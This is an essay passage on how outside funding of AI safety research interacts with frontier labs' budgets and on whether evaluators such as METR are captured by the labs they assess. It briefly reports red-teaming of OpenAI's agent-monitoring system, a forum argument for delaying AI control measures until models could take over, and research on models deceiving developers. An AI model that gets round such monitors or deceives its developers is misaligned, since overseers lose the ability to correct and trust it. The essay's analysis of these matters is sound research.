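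A dollar of outside research is rarely a perfect replacement for a dollar of the lab's own, though both predictions rest on the assumption that it is. A lab that does its own research learns about its own systems, can keep the results secret and may attract better staff. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, explains that crowding out is incomplete when contributors benefit privately from contributing. He was referring to the "warm glow" of giving to charity, but a lab's expertise and prestige would have the same effect in the model.

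Labs also can't cut spending below zero. If a lab spends 10 on a subject and donors add 40, the lab can offset at most 10, or 25 percent of the gift, by cutting its own spending. It can't offset any of a gift to a subject it doesn't fund.

Other assumptions behind Warr's result also fail, with less predictable effects. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result depends on contributors ignoring their effect on prices. A frontier lab is large enough to affect safety researchers' pay. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors don't know one another's incomes, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, shows that outside money can increase private giving when public goods differ from one another. An outside team that finds a flaw in a lab's monitoring might increase the lab's safety spending, because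 fixing the flaw costs the lab money.

### How lab budgets respond

No one seems to have directly measured the crowding-out rate at any frontier lab, so the nearest evidence comes from other settings. Andreoni tested the theory on 108 economics students. He put them in groups of three, gave each student seven tokens, and let them decide how many to put into a fund that paid the whole group. In other groups, each student had to put in at least two tokens, as a kind of tax. Self-interested players should have put in three tokens either way, with the tax replacing two they would have given voluntarily. On average, voluntary giving fell by 71.5 percent of the tax, and by 84 percent in the last round that each group played together.

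Crowding out was much weaker outside laboratory experiments. Andreoni cites estimates of 5 and 28 percent for government support to charities, and 13 percent for public radio. But these donors were people giving to causes they liked, and the satisfaction of giving matters less to a company.

Research on companies is more relevant. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of university science on American firms depended heavily on the form it took. University inventions replaced the firms' own inventions and reduced their demand for internal research, while people trained at universities made the firms more innovative. Advances in abstract knowledge had little or no effect. A later version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, describes how the researchers isolated causal effects using shifts in federal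 research budgets that affected some firms more than others.

If AI labs behave like these firms, a finished tool will replace much more lab spending than a theoretical paper will. The comparison is loose, though. Arora and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut research because startups were competing with them by selling the universities' inventions, and a safety nonprofit that gives its tools away doesn't pose that threat to a lab.

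Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the safety team at less than 5 percent of staff at every lab it lists, and less than 1 percent at one. The labs might keep these teams small because outsiders do the safety work for them, or because they don't much want it done. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* says that OpenAI never gave its safety team the resources it had promised. If so, OpenAI was already favoring other projects, and any money that outsiders saved it would probably have gone to those projects.

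OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The company contributed about £5.6 million to a fund of more than £27 million, so if anything, other funders' money attracted some of OpenAI's. OpenAI said the grant would pay for more projects that had already passed expert review. It also said that labs have no advantage in many kinds of useful research, which is a reason to expect outside work to add to theirs. Nobody outside the company knows whether it spent less on something else to make the grant.

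Accidents may affect labs' safety budgets more than outside research does. The forum post says that labs have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the Hugging Face hack, though it gives no figures. It compares safety effort to a thermostat, in that visible failures frighten companies and governments into doing more, the failures become rarer, and the effort falls. Outside research that prevents small failures could therefore reduce the pressure on labs to do their own safety research.

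This leads the author to the uncomfortable conclusion that labs perhaps shouldn't adopt AI control methods until their models could take over the world without them. Until then, the author would rather have the warning signs. This policy would be very risky, because nobody knows how to tell when a model has become that capable, and a warning sign can hurt people. The author calls the post's model simplified and admits to being very uncertain about the first point.

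### The dispute over human feedback

The longest argument about whether safety research has helped the labs is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. OpenAI was a nonprofit when he started, so donors probably paid for some of the early work.

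In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the project. He had wanted to study harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI system whose work people can't easily judge, and he thought researchers needed a working basic method first. He thought RLHF had done little for the companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

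Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF. In the comments, a critic called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

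Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer. This estimate covered the whole product, so RLHF's share would be smaller.

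Christiano and the critic never agreed on the share. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, and thought the difference between them was modest. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that the critic thought it was not economically viable. But the claim about Bing's training was an outsider's guess, and OpenAI's two models may have differed in other ways.

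Another commenter told Christiano that his work either achieved nothing for safety, if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or helped them build more capable AI, if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that the costs then have to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it limits his defense, because to whatever extent companies would have developed RLHF without him, he deserves less credit for making their models safer as well as less blame for speeding them up.

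The dispute also shows that a safety budget is a poor measure of how much a lab gains from safety research. If the critic was even partly right, RLHF helped OpenAI far more by improving its products than by saving it research costs.

### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks people in his field too often assume their work must be good for humanity. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he argues that no kind of technical safety research is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and for what. An AI system that reliably obeys its user can help that user write code for a more dangerous system. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings help its developers improve it faster. He says labs almost instantly adopt any method for making AI do what people want, both in their products and in their engineers' own tools.

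Critch wants researchers to decide whether to produce a result only after thinking about how particular companies and governments will use it. He isn't against the research, and he was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because the release helped the public understand what was coming.

A speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a related problem as a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they ask. As alignment improves, the system becomes profitable long before it becomes trustworthy. The speaker imagines a system that would earn its owner $1 billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the owner bears almost none of that harm.

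One reply is that some risks don't depend much on who uses the research. If the main danger is that nobody can control a very capable AI system, better control helps whoever has the system, and a researcher can reasonably work on control without predicting every use. Critch's argument is stronger when the main danger is a race between labs, because a method that lets each lab deploy sooner may leave all of them with less time.

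### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research is a more recent and much smaller case. It set out to speed up safety research with AI, because it thought safety researchers were adopting AI tools more slowly than people building more capable models. A user would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and its system would find the computing power, write the code, run the experiment and report back.

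In May 2026, its founder published a postmortem. He had raised $125,000 from investors and spent about $30,000 on computing in a final push, which roughly tripled his system's score on a set of AI research tasks. By then, newer models could match the result without his software. One of his other tools had essentially become a Claude Code feature, and Claude Code had also overtaken an early version of his system. He concluded that labs build most tools of this kind by default, and faster than an outsider can.

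Labs have also started to automate alignment research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, tested ideas for using weak models to supervise stronger ones and shared their findings in a forum. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude autonomously trained models to do better on public benchmarks.

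Coordinal is a good example of work that a lab would have done anyway, but not of a subsidy, since nothing suggests that Anthropic used its code or spent less as a result. If Coefficient Giving had agreed to fund the project, the donors' money would have been wasted. Besides discussing the labs, the founder blamed himself for attempting too much and showing his work to too few people. A friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it.

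### The case for paying anyway

Even a lab that acts only in its own interest will leave undone some work that would benefit it. Suppose a safety method would cost $30 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to each of five labs. No lab would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $50 million. If a donor pays the $30 million, the labs receive a subsidy, but the donor isn't replacing money they would have spent. Some evidence suggests that companies think this way. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that firms do more research when they use it themselves and less when their rivals use it.

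Published research also reaches developers with hardly any safety staff, which have little safety spending to cut. But they may not use it. The post addressed to donors argues that without legislation, companies can ignore any method that slows them down or reduces their profits. Wide publication can also increase the subsidy, because research that replaces a lab's own spending may save money at every company that adopts it.

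A donor might knowingly pay the subsidy because labs spend so little on safety compared with everything else. The lab with a budget of 2,000 spends 100 of it on safety. At a crowding-out rate of 0.5, a gift of 40 increases total safety work by 20 percent and the lab's other spending by 20 out of 1,900, or about 1 percent. The forum post also treats the freed money as not very important, for the same reason.

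Whether the gift does good on balance depends on how harmful the freed money is. If a dollar of it does h times as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, the gift is worthwhile when:

(1 − c) > h × c

At a crowding-out rate of 0.5, a gift does net good only if each dollar it frees does less harm than a dollar of safety spending does good. At 0.95, the harm must be less than about one-nineteenth of the good. A donor who trusts the lab might even count the freed money as a benefit. A gift that does net good could still be a worse use of money than funding work the labs would never have paid for.

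### Which research the labs benefit from most

Labs keep most of the benefit from some kinds of research and very little from others. The ratings below are rough judgments, since nobody has measured how much of the benefit labs keep.

| Research | What a lab gets | What others get | Likely crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | More reliable products | Safer products, if labs use the methods well | High for current models, low for theory |
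| Interpretability | Better ways to debug and monitor its models | Basic knowledge, and possibly a way to check a lab's claims | Medium |
| Evaluations | A list of faults to fix, and some reputation | An independent judgment | Medium for routine tests, low for independent review |
| Verification | Very little | A way to enforce limits on AI | Low |
| Governance | Sometimes favorable rules, often extra costs | Rules that apply to every lab | Low, but labs may spend more on lobbying |

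The subsidy argument is strongest for research on training methods, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. It does not apply to work that may only matter for much more advanced systems. *When is AI safety research harmful* says it is plausible that nobody else would do highly theoretical research, and that empirical research probably makes less difference.

Interpretability is harder to classify because labs now want much of it. OpenAI is working with Goodfire partly to debug its own training. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal from a fund that pays for outside research, says that labs favor certain kinds of interpretability and largely neglect others, such as detailed work on small models. It also lists resistance to attacks as neglected, but Anthropic's bounty program for defeating its safeguards shows that this is out of date. A subject that labs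 neglect may become part of their business within a few years, so donors would have to repeat this sorting often.

A lab can write its own test for whether a model helps with weapons, and it has good commercial reasons to do so. But only outsiders can evaluate the model independently, so their evaluations don't replace much of the lab's spending. The subsidy is more likely to be reputational, since a favorable evaluation helps the lab with customers and regulators.

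Verification means checking whether a company or country is obeying limits on AI, for example under a treaty. A lab gains very little from verification research and could lose a lot if it succeeded, so the forum post recommends that donors fund it, along with policy advocacy.

Labs do fund some advocacy. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for safety legislation. But the industry spends much more on lobbying than safety groups do. According to the post addressed to donors, 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, not all of it about AI, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. Companies may respond to more advocacy by lobbying harder against it. Donations would then achieve less, but the companies would be spending money instead of saving it.

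## Does dependence turn outside groups into extensions of the labs?

Policy advocacy and verification research do little for a lab's profits, which is one reason for donors to fund them. A group that depends on a lab has the opposite incentive, to stick to work the lab likes. Some critics think this incentive has already made much of the safety field an extension of the companies it studies. Their argument has four premises:

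1. Labs control things that outside groups need and can't get elsewhere.
2. The groups act to keep those things.
3. Labs would take them away from a group that displeased them, or the groups expect that they would.
4. The groups' agendas and findings therefore follow the labs' preferences.

The fourth premise is the conclusion, and it doesn't necessarily follow from the other three. An evaluator's staff could know that they will lose their access if they publish a harsh report, and publish it anyway. The third premise can be true even if no lab has punished anyone. An evaluator that wrongly believes Anthropic would expel it over a harsh report has the same reason to hold back as if the belief were true.

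### Gyges and the "Moloch" essay

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the case against METR in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei named it as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted. Gyges held METR to the standard for financial auditors. Under that standard, accountants would normally have to step aside if they had lived with or dated people at the client, or if their managers had lived with or dated the client's managers.

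Gyges also questioned METR's claim to financial independence. METR refuses the labs' cash but accepts their main product, tokens, which Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a Coefficient Giving-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

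Gyges also says that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, and that they know Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Gyges thinks "regulatory capture" is the wrong term because METR was never independent and never a regulator.

Much of this argues convincingly against comparing METR to a bank supervisor. But the point about size has nothing to do with dependence, since METR would be too small to supervise Anthropic even if its staff had never met anyone who worked there. The social and financial ties do matter, and METR might well fail the SEC's test of appearance because of them. They give METR reasons to go easy on Anthropic but don't show that it does. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would be a good idea and wouldn't require any lab's permission.

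The other leading version of the argument is about the whole field. It appears in an essay that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* relies on heavily and cites as "EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose". EA is effective altruism, and Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for traps in which everyone acts sensibly but the result is bad for all of them. The essay came out in March 2026, when Anthropic's staff were preparing to give away some of their new wealth.

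It describes a loop in which many effective altruists went to work at AI companies because they thought AI safety was important. Some of the companies became extremely valuable, which made those employees rich. They now give money to safety groups, including groups that assess their employers, and they get advice on their giving from people with similar views. Groups whose work fits with Anthropic's plans will tend to get funded, and groups that want to stop Anthropic will not, without anyone having to intervene.

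The essay responds to the obvious objection that this is just a community funding what it believes in. It argues that capture begins once the funding weakens a group's capacity to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if the group never needs that capacity. By that definition, a group could be captured while publishing exactly what it would have published anyway, which makes the charge much easier to prove but less serious. The essay's author admits that the weakest step in the argument is inferring capture from the preferences of many separate donors.

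### What the groups need and what they do to keep it

The first premise is clearly true of evaluators that study unreleased models or a lab's internal records. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Academics face the same problem. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) is a study of technology companies' ties to universities, in which Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless the companies give access to systems they protect as trade secrets.

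Money is easier to replace than access. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since found donors outside the usual AI safety network, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR still depends on the labs despite this new funding, because it needs their permission to test their unreleased models. Most safety groups would find it harder to attract such donors, because few are as well known as METR.

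The second premise is also well supported, at least for METR, which has admitted that its need for good relationships with labs affected how it handled some redactions. A smaller example is from September 2026, when METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. It then drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, the document the company publishes about a new model, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

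METR wasn't paid for this work, and it could have refused to sign the final version. But Anthropic, the company under assessment, had a chance to revise the summary, and readers can't see what it changed. METR disclosed the arrangement, and the changes may have been trivial. An outside group that relied less on Anthropic might still have insisted that the company put its comments in a separate document.

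### OpenAI's subpoenas

Whether labs would punish a critic is harder to establish, but companies in other industries have done so. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Imperial Tobacco had regularly funded a conference at the University of Toronto's law school but withheld the money after law students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

The most discussed AI case is the subpoenas, or legal demands for information, that OpenAI sent to critics during its lawsuit with Elon Musk. At least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company received them in 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI sought information about donors and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid to take over OpenAI. Particle News, a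 news summary service, reported that six of the groups had no part in the lawsuit.

The seventh, a policy group called Encode, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and campaigned for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. According to *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post that treats the subpoenas as an attack on the law's supporters, Calvin replied that the requested documents didn't exist.

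Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said instead that the company needed to preserve evidence for the Musk case and wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards.

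Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode, which had taken Musk's side in court on some points while he was running a rival lab. It is weaker for the six groups that weren't involved. OpenAI could also have asked them about Musk's money without demanding information about all their donors. Several of the groups denied taking money from Musk, and some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. The groups that received the demands reported consequences, including insurers refusing to cover them.

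Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas made it more expensive to criticize the company. They are evidence that a group can refuse all of a lab's money and access and still face legal bills for criticizing it, a problem the four premises leave out. They are poor evidence for the third premise, which is about labs withdrawing something a group needs, because OpenAI wasn't withdrawing anything from these groups, and most of them had little that it could withdraw.

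The subpoenas may also have affected groups that never received one. The OpenAI Foundation has an enormous amount of money to give away, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the foundation. A small charity hoping for a grant could easily conclude that it should keep quiet about OpenAI, even if the foundation's staff would never hold criticism against it.

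The record on access is more encouraging. Most of the known account suspensions look like errors, and Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticized the company. But a lab can let an agreement expire without giving a reason, and the evaluator and the public might not learn whether an unwelcome finding was the cause.

### What sponsored drug trials show

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding changes research findings. Most clinical trial reports list their funders, and many trials test similar drugs in similar ways, so researchers can compare manufacturer-funded trials with others. Hundreds of studies have made this comparison since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

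Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 of these studies, which together covered more than 8,000 trials. Its main results are risk ratios. For example, a ratio of 1.27 means that favorable results were 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies as in others.

| What the review compared | Risk ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Studies combined |
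|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies reached favorable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 of 100 sponsored ones did. The result on harms is the closest to a safety evaluation, but it is too uncertain to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ.

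The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard measures of quality and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. The review therefore concluded that the usual checklists for bias couldn't explain the gap. Its senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is a little strong, since the review rated the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low quality. Some of the gap could also have an innocent cause, such as companies paying for trials of drugs they already had good reason to expect to work.

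Sponsors can influence a study without falsifying anything by framing the question, choosing the design, reporting results selectively, or putting a favorable "spin" on the conclusions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even an honest trial of this kind would not reveal that a competitor's drug works better. An AI lab could similarly ask an evaluator whether a new model is safer than the last one, when the public wants to know whether either is safe enough.

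These findings apply best to evaluators that a lab selects and pays, such as Faculty, Accenture's AI business. They apply less well to METR and Transluce, which don't take a fee, and to nonprofits that rely on donations from a lab's shareholders. The manufacturers in the review often ran the trials themselves, and a favorable trial helps sell a drug much more directly than a favorable safety report helps sell a chatbot.

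This kind of bias is harder to check for in AI. Because the reviewers could read both the results and the conclusions of sponsored studies, they could see that the two matched less well than in other studies. When a lab redacts most of an evaluator's best evidence, as Anthropic did in November, outsiders can't make that comparison. There are also far too few AI evaluations to calculate a risk ratio. A handful of evaluators have each studied different models in different ways, and there is usually no independent study of the same model to compare with theirs.

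### Technology companies' money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for ties between technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched professors' websites and published CVs for awards and grants from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to graduate funding and past jobs, including internships. The percentages below leave out professors whose history they couldn't determine.

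| Professors | Direct funding from the companies | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97 percent figure includes people who had a single internship years earlier, and it leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics researchers because their history was unknown. If none of those 16 had any ties, the figure would be 65 percent. The companies had directly funded AI ethics researchers at the same rate as AI researchers in general, so there is no sign here that they singled out people who might criticize them.

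Abdalla and Abdalla's study measured professors' ties to companies but didn't compare what professors with and without ties had written. They acknowledge that they can't prove the companies meant to influence anyone, but they think money and repeated contact shift people's views regardless of intent. They note that Google reasoned the same way when it questioned a critical group's work because Oracle, another technology company, had funded it.

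The study covers elite universities before Anthropic existed, so it doesn't show how many of today's safety researchers have ties to labs. The mechanism it describes could easily be stronger at a nonprofit, because researchers there don't have tenure. But people who join safety groups have usually already decided that the labs are building something dangerous, which a computer science professor may never have considered.

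### What safety groups have published

The most direct evidence on the fourth premise is what dependent groups have written about the labs. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies' published plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Its July 2025 assessment used 65 criteria, scoring each from 0 percent if the plan didn't mention the subject to 100 percent if the measures were exemplary. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that no company came close to strong risk management, including those that advertise their concern for safety.

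SaferAI gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, and from Founders Pledge, according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and advises on projects including the rating method. SaferAI doesn't publish a conflict-of-interest policy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

SaferAI has nonetheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7, complaining that Anthropic had replaced precise commitments with vaguer ones. This is good evidence that Tallinn's money hasn't protected Anthropic from criticism. Google DeepMind's score also fell in 2025, so SaferAI wasn't criticizing only labs it had no ties to. The lower scores don't settle whether SaferAI's ratings are right, because Anthropic has still come first every time and nobody can run the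 same assessment with a different funder and adviser. SaferAI could clear up some of the remaining doubt by publishing a conflicts policy and explaining what its Anthropic adviser has influenced.

The Center for AI Safety is another counterexample. It once relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose main donors were early investors in Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center signed a public statement challenging the company's image as a safe developer. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI".

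Neither of these groups needs special access to Anthropic, so METR is a better test of the argument. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. In November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, a judgment any company would find unwelcome.

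Labs' preferences also appear to have changed what outside groups publish. METR did not challenge some redactions in its Frontier Risk Report, Epoch AI kept quiet about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence, though not the main conclusions, from what METR published in November.

So far, the labs seem to have had much more influence over the evidence and background that evaluators publish than over the evaluators' conclusions. The fourth premise is partly true of METR's publications, but the public record doesn't show that it is true of METR's findings. This is only partly reassuring, because METR has never reached a conclusion that required a lab to give up anything as valuable as a new model.

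### Questions nobody asks and groups nobody funds

Counterexamples like these are also limited, however many there are, because they come only from existing groups and completed studies. If dependence mainly affects which questions people ask, the published record could look healthy while the field ignores the questions that labs like least.

Suppose funders can pay for 20 projects of two kinds. In the first kind, researchers look for faults that a lab can fix. In the second, they study whether the lab should stop training larger models. Half the projects of each kind produce unfavorable findings, and the researchers publish all of those findings. Funders with no ties to labs pay for ten projects of each kind, while funders with ties pay for 16 of the first kind and four of the second.

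| | Funders without lab ties | Funders with lab ties |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on faults a lab can fix | 10 | 16 |
| Projects on whether to stop | 10 | 4 |
| All unfavorable findings | 10 | 10 |
| Unfavorable findings on whether to stop | 5 | 2 |

With the ties, the public would hear less than half as much about the question that matters most to the labs' business, even if every researcher were completely honest and right to feel insulted by any suggestion of bias. Someone who only counted critical reports would find ten in both cases and wrongly conclude that the ties made no difference.

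This has happened in other fields. Work by Fabbri and colleagues, cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that 40 percent of research projects sponsored by the food industry studied lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while only 10 percent studied highly processed food. Both are real risks, so readers of any one project would have had little reason to complain.

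The tobacco industry's research council was a more deliberate case. By 1986, its backers could cite more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. Outsiders learned the industry's reasons only when lawsuits made its internal documents public in the 1990s.

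The comparison with tobacco companies is unfair to AI labs in one important respect. Tobacco companies paid for research that would distract people from their product's dangers, whereas the labs and their shareholders have funded a great deal of research on the dangers of AI, such as models deceiving their developers. If this funding has skewed the agenda, it has probably favored dangers that a careful company could manage over the possibility that no company should continue developing AI. The funders may sincerely believe that research on manageable dangers is more useful.

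The "Moloch" essay predicts what would happen within five years if its worry about dependence is right. Money from Anthropic shares would make up more than about 40 percent of AI safety nonprofits' funding. Groups that had called for binding limits on the labs would grow more slowly than the field's average. METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found substantial government or other non-industry funding. By the essay's own test, the worry would be wrong if the field got most of its money from outside the industry and its findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

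The prediction about groups that want binding limits is the most useful of these. The first measures where money comes from but reveals little about its effects, and METR has already raised so much from other donors that the third may never apply. Even the most useful prediction could mislead, since a group might also grow slowly because it is badly run. A better test would examine the applications funders rejected. If Coefficient Giving and the advisers to Anthropic's staff published the subjects of those applications, with applicants' permission, researchers could check whether proposals unwelcome to the labs did worse than others of similar quality.

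### What the argument leaves out

Labs also need credible outsiders, which protects a well-known evaluator such as METR more than one that a lab could quietly replace. Anthropic has written this need into its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has sections on how to select outside reviewers and what access they get.

Evaluators can also turn to other labs. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither could put it out of business alone, and each might welcome a report on the other's failures. But if Anthropic withdrew METR's access to Claude, OpenAI couldn't replace it. Rivalry between labs also doesn't help an evaluator with a finding that every lab would dislike, such as evidence that nobody can yet monitor the most capable models reliably.

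Outside groups may also agree with the labs for their own reasons, and some of this agreement predates the funding. Many of Anthropic's employees already cared about AI safety when they joined, so donors and grantees may think alike because they came from the same movement. In that case, the grantees aren't simply obeying their donors, and cutting the financial ties would do little to change their agreement. A public that wanted an independent opinion would still have reason to look outside that movement.

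Outsiders influence labs as well. Anthropic revised one of its sabotage reports several times while METR was reviewing it, and OpenAI now has a list of gaps in its monitoring system to fix. A group that gave up its access to prove its independence would lose this influence, and the lab's models might be less safe as a result.

Staying close to a lab doesn't always bring influence, though, and insiders have used the argument that it does to justify almost any compromise. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the founders of the Partnership on AI in 2016, which brought companies together with universities and nonprofits to develop good practices. Access Now, a human rights organization, later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult outside groups systematically. Some nonprofit members had concluded that their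 real function was to make the companies look legitimate. A group that stays close to a lab for the sake of influence should therefore be able to name something the lab did differently because of the group, as METR can.

### Which groups fit the argument

| Kind of group | What only labs can supply | What is most likely to follow a lab's preferences | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that a lab chooses and pays, such as Faculty | Access and a large contract | Scope, emphasis and possibly findings | Best |
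| Unpaid evaluator with inside access, such as METR | Internal models and records | Which evidence it publishes | Partial |
| Research nonprofit with donors who own lab shares | Little, but its donors are hard to replace | Choice of topics | Partial |
| Rater that uses public documents, such as SaferAI | Almost nothing | Little | Poor |
| Advocacy group, such as Encode | Nothing | Little | Worst |

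These are rough judgments about kinds of groups, and individual groups will differ. Faculty comes first because a lab controls both its access and its fees, and because its parent company also sells Claude to other businesses. But Faculty's evaluations under the partnership have barely begun, so its rating is based on its incentives and the evidence from medicine, and a few blunt reports from Faculty could disprove it.

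Research nonprofits are the hardest to judge. No lab can cut off their donations, and many need only public models. If dependence does turn them into extensions of the labs, it does so by affecting which projects they propose and which groups get started. There is the least evidence about these effects.

The argument fits raters poorly, even those with awkward funders. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index again ranked Anthropic first, including in five of six areas. But *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that the index's expert panel also criticized the company for "questionable military engagements". The panel had no access to Anthropic's offices that it could lose by criticizing the company.

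The groups that least resemble extensions of the labs also know the least about what happens inside them. SaferAI could read Anthropic's safety policy and mark it down for being vague, but it had no way to discover, as METR did, that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research.

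## Ways to pay for outside scrutiny that the labs do not control

An evaluator needs Anthropic's permission to read the company's internal records, but anyone can pay the evaluator's staff, so a lab doesn't have to control the money for outside scrutiny or choose who does the work. The best evidence on what happens when companies lose that control comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

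Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditors. Some of the other rules look strict. An audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

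*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found this system largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, even when the true level was higher. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below what the researchers thought the measurements cost, so some auditors probably reported numbers they had never measured.

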